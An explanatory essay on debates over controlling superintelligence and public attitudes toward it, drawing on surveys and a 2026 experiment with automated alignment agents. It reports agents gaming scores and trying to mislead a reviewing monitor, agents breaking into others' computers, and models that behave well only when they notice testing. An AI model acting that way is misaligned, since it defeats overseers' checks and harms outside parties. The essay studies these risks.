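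The paradoxical order rules out only perfect obedience, which no human employee provides either. The point about prediction is also weaker than it looks. A novice can't predict a chess program's next move but can safely predict that the program will win, and engineers would need only a similarly general prediction that a superintelligence won't harm people. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can check every possible program for a given behaviour, but they can verify particular programs written to be checked. Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that a superintelligence might act for centuries and change itself as it does so, and then even a tiny chance of failure each year would eventually add up. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years is about 63%. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a similar position and adds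 that solving alignment would not be enough.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) leaves the question open and describes a range of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing training techniques are already mostly sufficient to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system more capable than its makers, and Anthropic would try to prove this and warn others so that companies don't build one. Anthropic hoped to learn which scenario was true by experimenting on powerful models.

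This is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain problem, provided that the experiments can tell the scenarios apart before it is too late. They may not, because a system that behaves well only because it has noticed the test can produce the same results as one that its developers have succeeded in making safe. Anthropic also earns its money from the models it would have to give up in the pessimistic case, so outsiders have some reason to doubt that it would readily recognise that case.

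Other researchers expect AI to do much of the alignment work. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years, and then use many copies of it to align more capable systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, but some researchers still favor the idea because AI could speed up safety research along with everything else it speeds up. The difficulty is that people must already trust the AI that does the aligning, and its errors would be hardest to detect where they most need its help.

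### Reasons to worry about something else

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks superintelligence presents no special problem of control. TVW reports that he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because AI will filter all the information people receive. He has compared early worries about superintelligence to demanding rules for jet airliners in 1925. Engineers made jets safe as they developed them, and LeCun expects them to do the same with AI by giving systems firm objectives and limits.

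LeCun and MIRI disagree mainly about whether people will be able to learn from failures. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. LeCun's comparison with aircraft works if a misaligned superintelligence causes small accidents first, but not if the first serious accident gives it lasting control. LeCun also thinks large language models won't lead to human-level AI, so he expects engineers to work on a different kind of machine from the one MIRI worries about.

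Other sceptics doubt that a superintelligence could do what its opponents fear. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a second doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where "the whole thing collapses" if one piece is out of place. He added that if this weren't so, designing drugs would be very easy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that predictions of doom can't be proved or disproved. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in effect that a cleverer AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

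Xing's point counts heavily against an attack by today's systems, but less against one by a superintelligence, which by definition would be a better virologist than he is. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test a prediction of extinction and report the result, but researchers can test many of the claims the prediction rests on, such as whether models deceive the people evaluating them.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives a conditional version of the "no special problem" view. He argues that AI is a normal technology that society can adapt to over time, "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Narayanan says people should take that possibility seriously, so he is closer to the pessimists on superintelligence than his general view of AI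 suggests.

Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who want to reduce suffering may have better priorities than AI. He accuses believers in superintelligence of confusing two meanings of intelligence, cognitive skill and the general ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he writes, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already run at 15% to 40% of their maximum physical efficiency, so nobody can double that efficiency more than a few times. He adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed steady or fell slightly. He concludes that greater cognitive skill would not bring runaway growth or let one AI system take over the world's infrastructure.

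Vinding is right that thinking faster doesn't create energy, which is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden abundance. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because a system that could outwit its owners could be dangerous without a better engine than theirs. He doesn't deny that AI is risky, but he asks whether altruists have properly considered what else their money and working lives could achieve, and he wants more basic research into what to prioritise.

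There is also a case for worrying about weapons before superintelligence. A superintelligence that nobody has connected to the outside world can't hurt anyone, so the danger comes from equipment that people already control, such as nuclear missiles and biological laboratories. If many people can already collapse civilisation, a superintelligence adds comparatively little risk. On some assumptions, the added risk falls with the square of the number of such people, so doubling the number would cut it to a quarter. Limited software that helps with biology would then be a more urgent threat than superintelligence. This calculation is based on the assumption that a superintelligence would mainly use existing equipment. The added risk would be larger if it could invent new weapons or persuade thousands of people to cooperate with it.

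None of these arguments depends on alignment being hopeless. LeCun and Vinding treat the catastrophe as improbable, which mostly reduces what is at stake in the formula. The argument about weapons is that another danger ranks higher. People who hold these views have little reason to campaign for safety research, even if they think alignment can be solved.

### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led all four of its surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Some respondents read a short argument by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system told to optimise certain things will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care about. For example, a system told only to cut a factory's costs might let the factory pollute more as long as that saved money.

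In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 41% of respondents to this question called the problem very important, and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. Respondents also compared its difficulty with that of other problems in AI, and 36% thought it was harder and 21% much harder. But they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

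Many of these researchers therefore think alignment is important and hard, but see no special reason to start working on it today. They may expect dangerous systems to arrive much later, or think that nobody can usefully study them until they exist. Some may find their own subject more valuable. Researchers with this view won't campaign enthusiastically for alignment, and they will be even less enthusiastic about a superintelligence that depends on it.

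Survey respondents also estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about that edition on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, across three versions of the question combined. The table shows how some of the answers have changed.

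| Edition | Researchers | Even chance of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | Want more safety research | Extinction or similar loss of power (median / mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 49% | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 69% | 5% / not given here |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% | 5% / 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 72% | 10% / 18.3% |

In 2024 the researchers expected to have 18 years to solve the problem, down from 45 in 2016. Support for safety research rose most between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast dates hardly changed, so earlier dates can't have caused most of the increase.

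The wording of the question affects the extinction estimates. In 2023, respondents who were asked about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median estimate of 10%. A separate group, asked about AI advances in general, gave a median of 5%, although the general question includes every outcome covered by the specific one. The answers can't be precise if a narrower danger seems more likely than a broader one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey after the 5% figure had led to a run of alarming headlines.

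The question behind the figure covered both human extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future. People who quote the figure often mention only extinction, as when Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The word "superintelligence" did not appear in the question.

The sample could be biased in either direction. For the latest edition of the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 10% replied, according to Portfolio. Researchers who worry about extinction may have been more likely to reply, though AI Impacts found in 2023 that most of the groups it compared had replied at similar rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it, which would bias the sample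 the other way. The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these conferences than they used to.

Some of those people give much higher figures. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman lists two more estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.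 Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

These people chose to speak during a public controversy, so their views can't be taken as representative of their colleagues'. They know the newest systems better than most academics, but their estimates differ by a factor of about seven, partly because they are answering different questions. The condition Williams attaches to his figure makes it a warning about policy as much as a judgement about alignment.

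In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania thinks an outsider can learn little from such numbers. A quarter of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, so he concludes that "the field can’t agree on anything". He is right that there is no consensus to defer to. A reader replied that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies, since both are far too high. That seems correct for anyone who would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 2% chance of crashing.

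Readers of the article also raised two technical difficulties. First, a forecaster may give a low figure because they expect governments to intervene, so that figure isn't a reason for governments not to. Second, forecasters also count futures in which AI never surpasses people, which lowers their estimates of the risk. Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 10% and the chance that superintelligence will ever exist at 50%. If all the risk comes from superintelligence, the risk once somebody builds it is 20%. The surveys therefore probably understate how dangerous the average respondent thinks superintelligence would be.

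Most of them, however, worry about other risks before extinction. In the latest survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Similarly, some voters think extinction is likely but put other issues first.

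### Evidence from experiments in 2026

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of the hope that AI can align AI in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in other AI models, including deceiving people, agreeing with whatever a user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The project came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

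For each fault, four agents first surveyed existing research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained a small, openly available model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read each other's results and try again.

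The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance. If a method raised a model from 60% to 80% on a test, it had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method achieves nothing on even one test, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on an easy one. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

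The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the methods could still leave much of a fault in place. In two runs on the tendency to agree with users, the complete system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because they could improve their methods after seeing the results and the people couldn't. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and take the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and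 refining what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, which suggests that money spent on this kind of research now buys more than it used to.

In another experiment, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of work, the early version scored 65% in a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result is the most relevant to superintelligence because a weaker system improved a stronger one. But the two models were close in ability, while a superintelligence would eventually be far more capable than anyone supervising it.

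Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the researchers caught. The monitors were copies of the model that did most of the research, so they might share its blind spots. The researchers also note that their agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined system might.

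The experiment suggests that faults people can already define and measure are easier to fix than previously estimated. It provides little evidence about faults nobody has thought of, or faults that appear only once in millions of uses or after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues list these among the remaining problems. They also cite a warning by the researcher Aleksandr Bowkis and his colleagues about the kind of question MIRI considers decisive, where flawed human judgement would let errors through. Bowkis and his colleagues warn that automated research is most dangerous on such questions.

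Other events that year were less encouraging. During the summer, AI agents being tested at leading companies took serious unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix this and could use its own advanced AI to help, but did not do so in time.

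Staying within authorised limits is among the most basic requirements for controlling a superintelligence, and OpenAI, one of the leading laboratories, couldn't guarantee it for a far less capable model. Optimists can fairly reply that the tests worked, since OpenAI found the fault and held the model back. A company that always did so could learn from its failures much as aircraft manufacturers do. Anthropic's intermediate scenarios fit both the successful experiment and the shelved model fairly well. The evidence counts against the most optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are nearly enough. It can't rule out the pessimistic ones, because nobody has yet tried to control a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

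### What people conclude from their doubts

Someone who doubts that people can control a superintelligence might ignore the subject, fund more research, or oppose building one. To oppose building one, they need only believe that the risk is too high now, and they can still fund research in the meantime.

Most AI researchers favor more research. 72% want more work on AI safety, so they probably don't think alignment is hopeless, although "AI safety" also covers problems much more ordinary than superintelligence. Despite their doubts, they don't agree on stopping. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*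 reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers in a small poll by the website Cybernews in October 2026 wanted companies to slow the most advanced AI. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, so a fair number must have seen the danger without asking for a slowdown.

MIRI and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. MIRI reached this conclusion as its doubts grew. It first tried to build a superintelligence, then spent years researching how to make one Friendly, and since 2024 has put most of its effort into persuading the public and governments to stop superintelligence from being developed. It gave up on alignment for now, but not on reducing the risk, because it thought a political solution had better prospects. Whether governments could enforce such a ban is a separate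 question.

The companies conclude that they should do the research while continuing to build, which doesn't follow from doubt alone. Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite his estimate of more than 10%, while Coxon, who shared the fear, left. Like other builders who warn about superintelligence, Hubinger may expect rivals to go ahead anyway, or he may think that researchers can learn to align advanced AI only by studying it.

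Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project. The group's 2026 plan calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, prepare for safe development and then resume. "We're not exactly de-growthers", he said in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, adding that people must avoid the risks if they want the abundance. He is among the few who doubt current methods and campaign for a pause but still want development to continue afterwards. The LessWrong questioner expected roughly this position to be common.

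People who say nothing because they have concluded that the problem is hopeless are the hardest to find, since they don't publish essays about it. Some voters may be among them, since most expect little or no human control over a superintelligence and very few treat AI as a priority. But the roughly one-third of Americans who in 2025 would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe had not ruled out such proof, though they mostly left it to others to work out how to provide it.

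## Would people want a superintelligence that was safe?

The LessWrong questioner assumed in 2015 that people would welcome a Friendly superintelligence. Some probably would, but several common objections to building one have little to do with losing control of it, and a few get stronger if it works perfectly.

Much depends on whether "safe" means obedient to its owner or Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. Yudkowsky could answer many of the objections by saying that a Friendly superintelligence would understand them. If people needed to do useful work or wanted to run their own affairs, it would leave them room to do so. An obedient one would do this only if its owner told it to.

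### Objections to a superintelligence that works

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, imagines self-driving trucks running along Interstate 35 day and night, loading and unloading. These trucks would do exactly what their owners want, and making them more reliable would only put Theusch out of work sooner. A superintelligence would create the same problem for nearly everyone whose work depends on knowledge or judgement. Retraining would help much less than it did after earlier inventions, because the superintelligence would also be better than people at most of the new jobs.

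Economists sometimes reply that people can earn a living even alongside a machine that does everything better, because the machine's time is limited and its owners will use it where it gains them most. But this doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an AI accountant costs 50 cents an hour to run and there is no shortage of them, no employer has a reason to pay a human accountant more than that for the same work. Governments could tax the owners and pay everybody an income, but Theusch would then depend on whoever paid it, and he might still miss the work. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would largely solve the problem of earning a living within a century, but thought they would dread the leisure because they had learned for so long to strive.

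Other people worry about human agency, the ability to decide and do things for oneself. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque whom the Los Angeles Times also quoted, finds AI wonderful for certain purposes but fears that people will overuse it, grow lazy because they no longer look things up, and lose personal connections. Better alignment might make this worse, since people rely more on an assistant they can trust.

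Jan Kulveit, one of Bostrom's critics, and his colleagues apply a similar argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could fill these roles, institutions might gradually stop responding to people, even if no machine rebelled and each step was sensible. A mayor might let an AI system draft the city budget because it does so better than the staff, and find ten years later that nobody in city hall can check its work. Wang's rejection of a "handover" of society partly reflects this concern, though he also fears losing control. People already rely on doctors and pilots without feeling diminished, but these experts are human, and patients can change doctors.

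A third objection is that a safe superintelligence would give its owners too much power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a Noema essay, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes the power structure around AI as feudal. He argues that a small corporate elite makes the decisions and tells citizens that they can't grasp the technical details and that slowing down would be irresponsible. He is writing about AI in general, but obedient superintelligence would make the problem worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but that a small group with obedient AI would need far fewer of them. On this view, solving alignment, in the sense of making AI obedient, removes a safeguard.

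O'Sullivan also objects that nobody has asked the public. He points out that citizens can debate transport policy without understanding engines, and can likewise decide whether the police should use software that predicts crime without knowing how engineers train a neural network. He thinks citizens should also decide whether to pursue human-level AI. He suggests giving citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses, putting some computing resources into public or cooperative ownership, and requiring developers to demonstrate safety first.

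Even someone who badly wants superintelligence can object to building it without consent, as Häggström did when he asked for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In principle, this objection is the easiest of these to satisfy, because a vote could settle it, at least for people who accept majority decisions. The vote would have to happen before a superintelligence was created, because even if a Friendly one asked for permission afterward, people could no longer choose a world without it.

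Some people object to making a superior being at all. In *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a doctrinal note on AI, the Vatican warns against looking to something people made for the fulfilment they should seek in God. It calls this idolatry, and says people would be worshipping themselves and would become enslaved to their own work. A more capable AI would make the temptation stronger.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued on secular grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could. He thought these jobs call for an understanding that comes only from living a human life. He reached this conclusion after being disturbed that people confided in ELIZA, a simple chatbot he had written ten years earlier to imitate a psychotherapist. He would still have objected to a superintelligence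 serving as a judge, even if its verdicts were better than any human judge's.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered an older religious objection by arguing that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. He also suspected that many people wanted to believe humans were superior, and thought they needed consolation more than argument. His point about souls doesn't address the Vatican's concern, which is about how people would treat the machine. His suspicion could apply to Weizenbaum, but a person can admit that a machine is cleverer and still want a human judge.

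### Surveys about today's AI

Recent surveys give some idea of how common these worries are, but most ask about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll behind the article that quoted Theusch and Opp. Of the 2,140 American adults polled between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too fast".

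About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, so at least about 60% must have said both. Only about half gave technological innovation that priority. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed people would remain under human control, but it wouldn't necessarily protect workers.

The September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found similarly mixed views. Americans were hopeful about scientific advances but afraid for jobs, and they wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so Americans both feared that AI would fail and disliked its likely results. In May, CBS News (2026) had asked 2,064 adults why companies encourage the use of AI. Large majorities named gaining power and replacing workers, while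 smaller majorities named scientific and medical advances. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The three more common worries could all come true even if AI were perfectly aligned. However, respondents rated only how high each risk was, so someone might think extinction less likely than unemployment and still oppose superintelligence mainly because extinction would be far worse.

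The University of Wisconsin survey comes closest to testing whether people object in principle. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. Respondents rated AI's risks and benefits on five-point scales. For society, 48.6% chose one of the top two ratings for risk, and 25.5% did so for benefit. For themselves, the figures were 24.1% and 25.3%. Many people therefore seem to expect AI to cause trouble for society but not for them.

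The survey also asked about moral statements. The table adds together everyone who agreed or disagreed at all.

| Statement about creating or using AI | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating it is wrong regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create it | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Not creating it would be irresponsible, given the potential benefits | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
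| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of it | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |

Roughly a quarter of Americans reject AI whatever its benefits, and about half don't. But the first statement sets aside only the benefits, so a person who agrees with it because they think AI is too dangerous could change their mind if AI were made safe. The second statement is a better sign of a religious or humanist objection, though some people who agree with it may mean that humanity can't be trusted with the power. In the same survey, 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human, a worry that would probably grow with a more capable machine.

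Eom and colleagues described AI to respondents with examples such as self-driving cars, apps that recognise faces and services that recommend films, so we can't infer from their answers what they would think of a machine that outperformed every scientist. Some complaints about current AI would disappear. For example, 53.3% of respondents had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, which a superintelligence would presumably do far less often. Worries about jobs and dependence are more likely to remain, because they grow with AI's abilities.

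Wanting slower development also doesn't mean wanting AI never to surpass people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% wanted strict regulation in August 2026 and 25% wanted minimal regulation. As in the title, people could use a superintelligence without putting it in charge if it only gave advice. Kulveit and his colleagues ask whether people would remain in charge for long if their adviser were nearly always right.

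### The argument that the idea serves its builders

O'Sullivan doubts that superintelligence is the right subject to discuss. He argues that AI companies benefit from warning about it. If a machine might destroy humanity, its makers look like indispensable guardians who need huge investments and few restrictions, while ordinary regulation looks trivial. If the machine is also inevitable, he writes, "we stop asking whether it should be built". Forecasts that place it five to twenty years away also help the companies, because the date is near enough to attract money and far enough off to postpone accountability.

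O'Sullivan thinks this draws attention away from harm that AI already does. His examples include warehouse workers whose movements are controlled through handheld devices, and badly paid content moderators who watch violent material so that others don't have to. As evidence that companies put profit first, he cites the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with the interests of capital.

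A claim can serve someone's interest and still be true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, which is a reason to check its figures against studies of real fires. Likewise, Altman's motives can't settle whether a superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Good and Vinge described superintelligence decades before anyone could raise billions of dollars by talking about it, and MIRI, which has no such system to sell, now wants governments to stop its development.

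The argument about distraction is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This doesn't rule out distraction among legislators or funders, whose time and money are more limited and who matter more to O'Sullivan's case.

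His claim that the companies use these warnings to avoid regulation has also become harder to defend. The Los Angeles Times reported that by autumn 2026, leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. He could answer that large companies often welcome rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

O'Sullivan says his proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives, and that seems right, since someone who expects it in five years could support all of them. But his complaint that debating alignment wastes time does depend on it, because the debate would be preparation if superintelligence were likely within a decade. His critique is more convincing as an explanation of why many people don't want superintelligence, which is that they hear about it mainly from rich companies that hope to own it.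 Two polls are consistent with this explanation. Semafor reports one by Bentley University and Gallup in which only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and Quinnipiac found that 45% have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies.

### Whether people would come to want it

People may be wrong about what they would want. Those who object to superintelligence rarely mention a particular person it would save, because nobody yet knows who that would be. If a safe superintelligence could cure a child's cancer, the parents would hardly refuse the cure just because it came from a superior being. Bostrom's argument about lifespan extends this reasoning to everyone alive. Abundance might also change minds. A person who fears unemployment today is imagining losing a wage, and might feel differently after several years of a larger income without a job.

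If people saw superintelligence doing good, religious and humanist objections to it might weaken as quickly as objections to in vitro fertilisation did. A Harris poll in 1969, when the method still seemed like science fiction, found that most Americans thought creating "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born healthy in England in 1978, and that year more than half of Americans told pollsters they would use the method if they were married and couldn't have a child otherwise.

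People remember the technologies that won acceptance, but nuclear power still faces strong opposition in many countries, and many Europeans still avoid genetically modified food. In vitro fertilisation became accepted, but couples who disapproved could ignore it, and everybody could see how the first children turned out before deciding. Nobody could opt out of a world with a superintelligence in it, and even a small trial would require building one.

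A technology's eventual success doesn't prove its opponents wrong. When power looms spread in early nineteenth-century England, handloom weavers' earnings collapsed. Later generations got cheap cloth, but many of the weavers died poor. Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), a history of such disputes from coffee to transgenic crops, argues that resistance comes largely from people who expect to lose while others gain. If he is right, sharing the gains from superintelligence would win over more people than explaining them.

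People may also use a technology that they wish didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues showed this in a 2023 experiment with American students. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students kept it, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up. Many used the app mainly because others did. People might take up superintelligent assistants for the same reason, since an employee without one couldn't compete with colleagues who had one. High usage would then be weak evidence that people wanted superintelligence.

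There is little sign so far that using AI makes people approve of it. The Bentley–Gallup poll found that nearly four in ten Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years in which attitudes had improved. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents. In the Pulse of NH survey, 50% called AI good for them personally, but 57% called it bad for society. Current AI has cured few diseases, though, so people may respond differently to a superintelligence that cured many.

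### What a survey would have to ask

Existing surveys mostly don't separate fear that a superintelligence would go wrong from dislike of what would happen if it worked as intended. The Future of Life Institute's online survey, which accompanies a book by its president, Max Tegmark, includes the question "Do you want superintelligence?" But respondents first read about the worry that superintelligent machines might end up controlling people, so someone who answers "no" could be afraid of that or could dislike the whole idea. The institute had published answers from 14,866 people, but they chose to take part, so they can't represent the public.

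A better survey would describe a working superintelligence and randomly change one feature at a time. The table lists five suggested features, each with two versions.

| Objection | Some respondents read | Others read |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of failure | Independent tests have shown that people can control it | Experts disagree about whether people can control it |
| Work and income | Everyone receives a good income and can work if they wish | People live on what they can still earn |
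| Human agency | People make all important public decisions | The system makes most of them |
| Concentration of power | An elected international body controls it | One company controls it |
| Lack of consent | Most people in every country voted to build it | The company decided to build it |

Five features with two versions each give 32 possible descriptions. If 2,000 people each judged four, the researchers would have 8,000 answers, or about 250 per description. To measure the effect of ownership, they would compare the roughly 4,000 answers about descriptions with a company as owner to the roughly 4,000 with an elected body, since assigning descriptions at random would balance the other features between the two groups.

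Suppose that 20% of people wanted the superintelligence in the worst version, 40% wanted it once tests had shown that people could control it, and 65% wanted it when the other four features were also favourable. With these invented numbers, fear of failure would account for 20 percentage points and the next four objections for 25. The remaining 35% would include people who object to a superior being under any conditions, and the researchers could ask them why.

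Researchers would also have to check whether respondents believed the description. In Public First's 2024 survey, nearly half of those asked to imagine a superintelligence expected it to seek power, and a sentence about successful tests might not reassure them. After each description, the researchers could ask how likely the system was to escape control, then look separately at people who thought this very unlikely. It would also help to ask whether respondents would want such a machine, merely put up with it, or urge others to build it, because people who would only tolerate it would not advocate building it.

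In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people could choose between "never" building superintelligence and waiting for proof of safety, which is fairly close to asking whether they would want a safe one. But the 30% who chose "never" may include people who think such proof is impossible and who might accept a superintelligence if they believed it was safe.

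## Why does beneficial AI attract more advocates?

Beneficial AI has more advocates than superintelligence mainly because people can support it without agreeing on whether anyone should build a superintelligence. In the early days of AI safety research, supporting the research also meant supporting a plan to build a superintelligence, because the main organisation doing the research intended to build one.

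### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its tax filings, quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky saw no conflict between speed and Friendliness, because he thought Friendliness was a fairly small part of the engineering.

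*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained the engineering at nearly book length. The AI had to stay Friendly however intelligent it became, so Yudkowsky ruled out the safeguards most people think of first, such as locks and false beliefs. These may control a weak system, but one that keeps getting smarter will eventually escape or notice that it has been deceived. He wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," so he wanted an AI that had no wish to escape and that understood its programmers' intentions well enough to correct their mistakes.

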